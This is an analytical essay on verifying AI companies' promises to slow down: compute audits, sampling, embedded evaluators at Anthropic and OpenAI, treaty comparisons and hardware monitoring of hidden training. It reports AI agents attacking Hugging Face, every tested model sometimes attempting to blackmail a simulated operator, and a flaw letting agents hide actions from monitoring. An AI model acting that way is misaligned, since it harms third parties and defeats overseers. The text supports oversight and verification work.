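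A cap on the share of compute a company spends on capabilities research allows more research as the company's total compute grows. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent initially leaves capabilities research with 30 per cent of its former compute. If total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, capabilities research is back to its original amount of compute after about ten months. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but holding it at a fixed level would require repeatedly lowering the percentage or limiting GPU-hours instead.

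IFP, a policy institute in Washington, proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and encouraging companies to move resources to safer uses only after they pass one. This would avoid slowing companies down unnecessarily, but they would have to declare how far they had automated their research as well as how they had used their compute.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that has agreed to slow down has much more reason to manipulate its accounts. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them. Dean and Larsen worry most about two weaknesses that don't require an outright lie: capabilities research on compute that the accounts leave out, and research that drifts into the wrong category. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent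 even under strong pressure to cheat, but nobody has yet built such a system or tested it against a company determined to deceive it.

An error of 6 per cent would matter more for some promises than for others. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a declared 20 per cent could be 26, which is 30 per cent more capabilities research than promised. The agreement might survive that, because the company would still have made most of the promised cut from 66 per cent. A ceiling on the largest training run might not survive the same error. For a company with a million chips, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips. If each is rated at 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, they could complete a run of about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

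### Checking the accounts by sample

The 30 randomly chosen projects let the auditor and the public test the classification. Dean and Larsen would choose them in proportion to compute, so a project that uses ten times as many GPU-hours is ten times as likely to be chosen on each draw. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample invoices in proportion to their value.

If a fraction f of the compute in the sampled pool is mislabelled, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project in 30 is

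1 − (1 − f)^30.

If a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, the chance that 30 independent random samples include some of it is 96 per cent (1 − 0.9^30). If a fiftieth is mislabelled, the chance is 45 per cent (1 − 0.98^30).

Sampling runs at random in proportion to the compute they used partly solves the nuclear inspectors' problem of finding a single empty container among a thousand. If a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled run is 96 per cent, whether that tenth went to one huge training run or 50 small experiments.

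The pool is also fairly small. If it consists of the 11 per cent of compute that the slowed-down company spends on non-capabilities research, a tenth of the pool is only 1.1 per cent of the company's compute, so the sample could reveal quite minor cheating there. But the sample can't reveal capabilities research that the company has logged as customer traffic, which takes up more than half its compute, or hasn't logged at all.

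An auditor who draws a mislabelled project must also recognise it. That means reading a description of, for example, a study of how models follow instructions, and seeing that its main effect is to make them more capable. If the auditor recognises half of the mislabelled projects, the 96 per cent falls to 79 and the 45 per cent to 26. If the auditor recognises one in five, the 96 per cent falls to 45. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the recognition rate could well be low. An auditor who could read the code would recognise more mislabelled projects than one who had only the company's summary.

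If the auditor draws a new sample every two weeks, the chance of drawing a project from the mislabelled fiftieth rises from 45 per cent after one report to 84 per cent after three. But a disguise that fools the auditor once will probably fool the same auditor again, so repetition does less to improve the chance of recognising a bad project. Three reports also take six weeks, which is a long time when the companies are so close together, and the auditor would still need time to investigate.

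Physical measurements could provide a separate test of a company's declarations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows experimentally that the current a chip draws can reveal undeclared training, but only if it is compared with complete and genuine recordings of permitted work.

### Dating the first internal use of a model

Lifland argues that checking whether a company has waited before using a new model internally requires nearly the whole system of compute accounts, because the company could use the model on chips that the auditor isn't watching.

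To verify Anthropic's trial rule, which keeps a new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days, an auditor would first have to search internal inference records for the model. Dean and Larsen's log would help, since it records the model and time of each internal job and links to any research the job started. The auditor could not rely on the published split, because a company could break a 14-day rule on the third day without changing any percentage in its fortnightly report.

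Because the rule exempts safety work, finding the model in the log would not prove a violation, and the auditor would still have to determine whether the use was permitted. According to Lifland, the auditor must also separate internal from external workloads and make sure that a model serving customers isn't doing research that comes back into the company. Finally, the auditor has to account for all the compute.

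Lifland divides the auditor's work into confirming the company's declared split of compute and ruling out hidden compute. The second task resembles the IAEA's search for undeclared sites after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered. Hidden compute could include chips rented through another firm, so the auditor would need contracts and cloud bills as well as the company's own log.

Longer delays would be easier to check. Amodei wants legislation to include what he calls speed limits, which Mynavi News reports would be waits of about 60 to 90 days. An auditor who took three weeks to find a violation would be too late to enforce a 14-day delay but could still stop most of the forbidden use under a 60-day delay.

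### Incidents that a company has not noticed

An honest company with complete records can still give a false declaration if it doesn't know what its own systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a rival had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it had any incidents to report, OpenAI could have truthfully answered that it knew of none of this kind. Fortune reported that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

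The value of a promise to report promptly therefore depends on the starting date. For an incident such as the June 2026 access to an Australian Medicare portal, a useful declaration would give the dates when the access occurred, when the AI developer learned of it and when it told the people affected. SB 53 counts its 15 days from discovery, which would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report the Hugging Face attack if the law applied. It might not have, because SB 53 generally treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk.

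If the deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, the rule is fair to a careful company that was still surprised, but it rewards a company that doesn't look. Counting from the incident itself gives companies a reason to look, though it can penalise one for missing something nobody could reasonably have found. To address both problems, an agreement could set a short deadline after discovery and require a minimum standard of monitoring. An auditor could test the monitoring by staging harmless incidents and timing how long the company took to notice them.

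Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News. Competitors could at least read these reports, whereas they can't read the ones companies submit to California. After the Hugging Face attack, such a report would have named the company responsible, which the victim's earlier disclosure had not done.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

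Competitors have once gone beyond reading each other's declarations and tested each other's models. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each gave the other access through its ordinary programming interface, so neither had to hand over its model weights. Each also relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

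The tests found weaknesses in both companies' models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to make them break their safety rules. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. It judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but every model it tested sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator.

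These findings are more credible than a system card's in one respect, because neither tester had a commercial reason to flatter the other. Each also chose tests that the other had not designed its model to pass. But both companies had agreed to the exercise and its publication, and either could have refused if it expected very bad results. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, so customers were already using models that the exercise had not covered.

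The arrangement was also fragile. Wired reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but had promised to keep access open for safety testing. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. The collaboration between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Bloomberg reported in September 2026 could include a similar exercise, but joint safety work can take other forms.

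Cross-testing could help check only one of the six test provisions, safety testing before release, and only if companies shared models before releasing them. Testing a finished model shows a rival how it behaves, but not how much compute was used to train it or whether the company's own staff had already been using it for months.

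## Inspectors inside the company

An inspector working inside a company could find out when it trained a model and who was already using it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators in to check the company's safety work. No agreement between the two companies depends on what the evaluators find, but the terms each company accepted show how much access it will grant when no law or treaty requires it.

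### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to bring in inspectors. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

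Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of a model's network). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last exception to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

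Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

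Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They see more and publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
3. They also get employee-like access.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. New partners start with fewer rights so that Anthropic can find out whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

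The terms of METR's reviews have changed considerably since its earlier work for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more evidence, including a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, which was that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

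The evidence was harder to publish because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, a much broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. METR had begun the work months earlier, which may explain the difference. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. A competitor reading the report would have to trust METR's judgment on those points.

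### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of unfinished models. What each assessor sees depends on its task:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
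- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

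Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the arrangement looks like contract work. A rival would get little assurance from a contractor whose job is to help its client train models.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR, which already knew the site, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could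 redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

### Apollo's principles

Apollo's project has the most detailed published rules. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's secret efforts to defeat its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
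2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Writing down the claims before the inspection makes it harder for either side to change the question after seeing the evidence. It also limits what the inspectors can examine. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers the agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

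Apollo applies a similar principle to publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction because it dislikes the conclusion. Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its case, and its two reports will list the questions it could not assess.

Apollo also can't publish information an employee shares in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

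Suppose these rules governed a promise to keep a new model out of internal use for 14 days, and an engineer told Apollo that a research team had begun using the model on day three. Apollo would look for the team's requests in the inference records. If it found them, it could report the breach as its own finding. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and OpenAI could refuse. Competitors would then learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but probably not what it was.

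A refusal of that kind is useful only if it has consequences. Under managed access at chemical sites, a host that withholds something has to show its compliance in another way. An agreement between AI companies could borrow this rule and treat an unexplained refusal as grounds for a wider search.

### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several safety researchers say the November programme doesn't provide it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

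Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This arrangement is bad for whistleblowers, particularly at a company that had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier over alleged leaks.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires an independent evaluator but doesn't mention employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks that the programme may well satisfy the Accord and that OpenAI chose credible partners, but that the programme falls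 short of what Altman pledged. His assessment seems right on the published terms.

How much this matters for a pacing agreement depends on what the evaluator has to find. An evaluator checking the size of a known training run needs the chip records and would gain little from staff chatter. But records of a known run won't lead the evaluator to a second, secret one, while a stray remark in a chat channel might. Von Arx makes the same point about safety work when she says employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

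### How this differs from treaty inspection

The following table compares the two arrangements with inspections under New START, as they worked until 2020, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Feature | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inspector? | The other country | The OPCW, an international body | Anthropic | OpenAI |
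| What triggers a visit? | The other country uses one of its 18 visits a year | The OPCW selects a plant, or another state demands a challenge inspection | Nothing, since the team is there continuously | An agreed project, such as Apollo's four months |
| What may inspectors see? | Declared weapons and bases, with warheads under covers | What they need to check for weapons work, while the host shields secrets | What Anthropic's risk staff see, apart from three excluded categories | Material relevant to agreed questions, models and periods |
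| Who receives the findings? | The other country | The OPCW, which answers to its member states | The public, after redactions | Mainly OpenAI and the public, after redactions |
| What follows a violation? | Talks in a joint commission, and possibly withdrawal | Demands for correction and collective measures by the members | Publicity | Publicity |

METR's arrangement is stronger than a treaty inspection in one way, because its team works permanently inside the company's office. The team doesn't have to guess when to visit, and the company can't tidy up before inspectors arrive. Even the American inspectors who spent 13 years at Votkinsk had to stay outside the factory.

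The treaties do better in the other rows. Suppose company B suspects that company A has started a forbidden training run. B could send METR its evidence, but METR would have no duty to investigate, and its agreement with A might not cover the question. B has no right to demand a visit, to see the results or to appeal if METR finds nothing. The evaluators check a company's promises about its own safety and tell the public, so a competitor gets the same information as everyone else, at the same time.

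Public reports can come too late for competitors. METR's review of 5 November appeared 113 days after the date of the models it assessed, and the summary of the summer exercise at OpenAI appeared 72 days after the exercise ended. These delays are reasonable for careful safety research, but if a six-week lead is valuable, a competitor would need an answer within days. An agreement would therefore have to provide for short confidential notices well before any public report.

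Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous practices before they hurt the public. The comparison explains well why METR needs desks and internal tools, but Anthropic concedes that it is imperfect. The biggest difference is that an examiner works for a regulator that chooses its own staff and can order the bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, though it can publish its opinion, which a bank examiner normally can't do.

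### Which promises the evaluators could check

An embedded team could probably check better than anyone else whether a company waits as agreed before using a new model internally. If its members use the same tools as Anthropic's staff, they may notice a new model the day it appears there. They could then ask which teams are using the model and whether the work qualifies for the safety research exemption. A team limited to a list of agreed models, as at OpenAI, might never learn that a new one existed.

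Evaluators checking a ceiling on the largest training run need the number of weights to calculate a run's size from the model, but the architecture exception could well cover that number. They could still calculate the size from the chips, but they would have no independent figure to compare it with. If the declared chips accounted for 3 × 10^26 operations and the model's size implied 5 × 10^26, the difference would be good evidence of undeclared chips. An agreement could let evaluators see the number of weights without the rest of the design.

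METR's first task at OpenAI is to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour. This is close to checking a ceiling on the size of runs, but OpenAI identified the run, and METR would need a different assignment to verify that no larger one exists.

### One evaluator at two companies

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the closest rivals in the industry. It was not set up as a common inspectorate, but it has some of the features one would need. Its staff know how both companies work, and it could apply the same definition of a training run or a new model to each. Because both use METR, neither could easily dismiss the other's evaluator as inferior to its own.

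The same position makes METR a possible route for leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed precautions, including having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR's agreements with both companies suggest that no such bar now applies to whole organisations, though one could still apply to individuals.

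An evaluator can leak a company's methods by accident. After seeing one company solve a problem in training, the evaluator may ask the other company why it doesn't use the same solution, and that question alone reveals the method.

Anthropic separates the teams. The six evaluators work under enforceable agreements, and no one else at METR has access to their work, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets from METR evaluators working inside OpenAI. But it also prevents the evaluators in one company from comparing findings with those in the other, which a common inspectorate would have to do if the companies interpreted the rules differently.

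A common inspectorate could avoid this problem by sharing methods and verdicts while keeping each company's evidence separate. METR and the companies would first agree in writing on what counts as a violation. Each embedded team would then apply the rules and send a small central office one of three answers: the company complied, it did not comply, or the team could not tell. The central office would pass the answers to both companies at the same time. If the teams seemed to apply a rule differently, the office could test both teams on the same invented case instead of looking at real evidence.

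Outside attackers are harder to keep out by contract. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that held the secrets of two leading AI companies would be a more attractive target than METR was, which is a good reason to keep the evidence on each company's own machines, as OpenAI did in the summer.

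METR's double role may therefore limit what it gets to see, because Anthropic withholds architecture details partly on the grounds that evaluators can work elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off between transparency and security, although here the feared loss is commercial.

### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time reading internal documents while also trying to design its own tests. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security views the arrangement more favourably and hopes it becomes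 standard.

Krell is probably right about a general safety audit, but checking a specific commitment could take fewer people, because they could work from samples. Dean and Larsen's proposed review of 30 projects every two weeks would give each of the six evaluators five projects, which leaves two working days for each and no time for anything else.

Good records would save more time than extra staff would. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. That was one incident, and the company was cooperating. A company under suspicion could use up much of a six-week window just by being slow.

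### Who chooses and who pays

Both companies choose their own evaluators and can choose different ones next time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators lack uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks.

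The best evidence for this criticism comes from the evaluators. METR and Redwood said that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, and that their edits and OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR needs an invitation, whereas a New START inspector could return the following year under the treaty, however annoyed the host was.

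A second problem is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, yet it directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators argue against this kind of commercial tie. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for funding, and it thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

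METR takes no money from the large AI companies, although it accepts free access to their models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics still doubt its independence because METR and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement. METR's suggestion that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold is evidence against such leniency. In a pacing agreement, OpenAI would also need to be convinced that METR wasn't lenient with Anthropic. It might want a veto over who inspects Anthropic, and Anthropic would have the same right over OpenAI's evaluators. Each company could also nominate the other's evaluators, which would be closer to how the superpowers arranged inspections. That would remove the suspicion of leniency but increase the fear of espionage.

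### Who controls publication

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 5 October, however, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publications, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced that it would have no veto over METR.

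Anthropic says the account of its demands doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI says it sought only its standard right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. METR, an evaluator, proposed on 14 October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

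The companies' concern about secrets is reasonable, because information about how a company trains its models can help a competitor copy the method as well as help an evaluator judge the danger. Each redaction in a safety report leaves readers less able to judge the argument for themselves. But a competitor that only wants to know whether a training run stayed under a compute ceiling doesn't need the argument if it trusts the evaluator. Anthropic lists compute among its commercially sensitive information, so it would probably want to redact the figure. An agreement could allow that as long as no company could redact the evaluator's finding on whether the run stayed under the ceiling.

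### Inspecting the whole company

All these arrangements leave parts of the company out of sight, and a company that wanted to cheat would put the forbidden work there. Suppose evaluators can examine 80 per cent of a company's compute and would find a violation in that part nine times out of ten. The company knows which 20 per cent they can't see, and if it uses those chips, their chance of finding the violation is close to zero. If it placed the violation at random, they would find it 72 per cent of the time, which is above the 60 per cent needed to deter cheating in the earlier example.

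This is the main argument for whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors could pursue a question in any team, data centre or set of records that the company controls. They would start with a list of all its chips and staff, and the company would have to justify each exclusion. Apollo's approach starts instead with agreed claims, and inspectors get the access needed to test them. That suits research into deceptive models, but it can't establish that a company has paused a kind of training everywhere.

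Companies would have serious objections. Inspectors with such broad access could learn nearly everything of commercial value, including the material that Anthropic withholds even from METR. Customer data and legal advice belong partly to other people, or have protections that a company can't sensibly give up for a competitor's benefit. The work would need far more than six people. Even an inspection of the whole company could miss chips rented in another firm's name.

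A company could answer some of these objections by limiting when the wide search is allowed. A small resident team would do routine checks, and the full powers would apply only if the team found inconsistencies, such as an electricity bill that implied more chips than the company had declared. A competitor could also request a full search, but the inspectorate would decide whether its grounds were good enough, which would discourage requests meant to uncover secrets. The right to request a search might still go unused, as happened with challenge inspections of chemical sites. To prevent that, the inspectorate could also carry out a fixed number of full searches each year at companies chosen by lot, so that a search would no longer amount to an accusation.

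## What makes models and computation hard to inspect

An inspector with access to every building and record at an AI company would still have to work out what its chips had computed. Treaty inspectors seldom had this problem, because they mostly checked physical objects they could count, measure or watch being destroyed.

### Missiles, chips and weights

Five properties made missiles comparatively easy to verify. AI chips share most of them, but the weights of a finished model share almost none.

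| Property | Missile | AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count it | Yes, by serial number | Yes, though there are millions | No, because nobody can tell how many copies exist |
| It gives off a signature | Size, shape and the warhead's radiation | Heat and power use, mainly in large numbers | None in storage |
| It takes time to build | Years for a large force | Months, in a few specialised factories | Weeks or months to train, minutes to copy |
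| Copying it is expensive | Yes | Yes | No |
| A witness can confirm its destruction | Yes | Yes | Only for one copy |

A company that had promised to delete a model could not prove it had done so by erasing one copy in front of a witness, because another copy might be on a drive in somebody's desk. The company could show that a machine's memory no longer held the weights by filling the whole memory with random data and reading it back, but examining that machine would not reveal copies stored elsewhere.

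A computation is a process, not an object, so it is even harder to inspect afterwards. Uranium processing leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping the walls, but once a training run ends and the chips clear their memory, they look the same as chips used during those months to answer customers' queries.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore concentrate on chips and the work they do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 methods and gives three reasons for this focus. Large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the number of operations can be measured. Production is also concentrated, with fewer than two dozen factories making advanced chips in 2023.

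Ansari warns that these advantages are shrinking. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. Developers have also trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. Models of that size are far behind the frontier, and it is unclear whether the technique can produce frontier models.

### Proving what a training run did

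A company could prove what a training run did by letting a checker repeat small parts of it. The method relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A company can therefore hand over the hash of its training code without revealing the code.

The proof has four steps:

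1. The company commits itself. Before training, it gives the checker hashes of its code and training data. During training, it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and hands over the hash of each. It can't swap any of these files later, because the new file would have a different hash.
2. After the run, the checker picks some segments at random, each covering the training between one checkpoint and the next. The company must not be able to predict which ones.
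3. In a facility that both sides trust, the company loads the checkpoint from the start of a chosen segment, along with the code and data. The machines confirm that the files match their hashes and then repeat that stretch of training.
4. The machines compare the result with the next checkpoint. Only the answer, "match" or "no match", leaves the facility.

Even a small sample takes a lot of computing to repeat. Suppose that a run used 100,000 chips for 90 days and that the company saved 1,000 segments. Repeating ten of them would take 1 per cent of the original computing, or 1,000 trusted chips for 90 days or 10,000 chips for nine. The second option would fit into a six-week response window, but the chips would cost $300 million at $30,000 each, the price assumed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Shorter segments would take less computing to repeat, but the company would have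 to store more checkpoints.

A rerun may also fail to match the original exactly even if the company is honest, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes reruns for inference and for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and accepts results within a small tolerance, though any tolerance gives a dishonest company some room to hide things.

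That room may be unnecessary for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that models gave results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together were the same, except in a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results of several types of Nvidia chip. The experiments did not cover training, where a checker would have to reproduce the combined computation of thousands of chips.

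If the chosen segments match, the checker has good evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared model. The checker can then calculate the number of operations from the code and the number of steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a company might be able to construct a convincing record of training it never did, and that detecting this takes further tests. Under a ceiling on training, a company would be more tempted to leave out the early part of the run than to invent training. The checker should therefore always examine the beginning, where the weights should be random numbers generated by an agreed procedure.

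Even a perfect proof covers only the run the company put forward. If the company has 100,000 chips and used 60,000 for this run, the proof doesn't cover the other 40,000. Those might have been serving customers or doing a larger run over a longer period. To verify a ceiling or a pause, the checker also has to account for every other chip.

### Finding work that nobody declared

Some of that accounting can rely on physical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

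They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise on a program that had learned from the other three. The program caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the hardest one 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An additional rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A secret 90-day run slowed this much would take 125 to 293 days, which would give rivals more time to find it.

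Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used the chip's own sensors. That method averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy against disguised training but caught the hardest disguise only 42.6 per cent of the time. The more serious problem is that a chip's readings pass through software the company controls, so the company could forge them. An external probe avoids this, but somebody has to install and guard it.

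Kimpson gave the monitoring program examples of permitted work only and had it flag anything different, so the checker doesn't need to anticipate every disguise. In a November 2026 test on one H200 GPU, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor's weak point is its reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised the alarm during almost all idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the reference was contaminated with training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. A checker can test the monitor on work known to be training, but this exposes only some of the failures, so the checker also needs to control how the reference is made.

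False alarms would also be a problem at scale. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, though that rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. A checker might ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of chips together. But neither experiment tested a cluster, and both used hardware hosted by the same engineering firm, Amodo. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights.

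Power readings could still fill a gap in Dean and Larsen's compute accounts by revealing training that a company had recorded as customer traffic. They would be much less useful for finding research that consists of inference, such as an AI agent writing code for the next model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the traffic into and out of the data centre instead. A device on every cable carrying that traffic would hash all of it, and the company could see that the checker received only hashes. The checker would later pick hashes at random, and the company would have to produce the original data and show which declared job it came from. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that misreported one record in a thousand.

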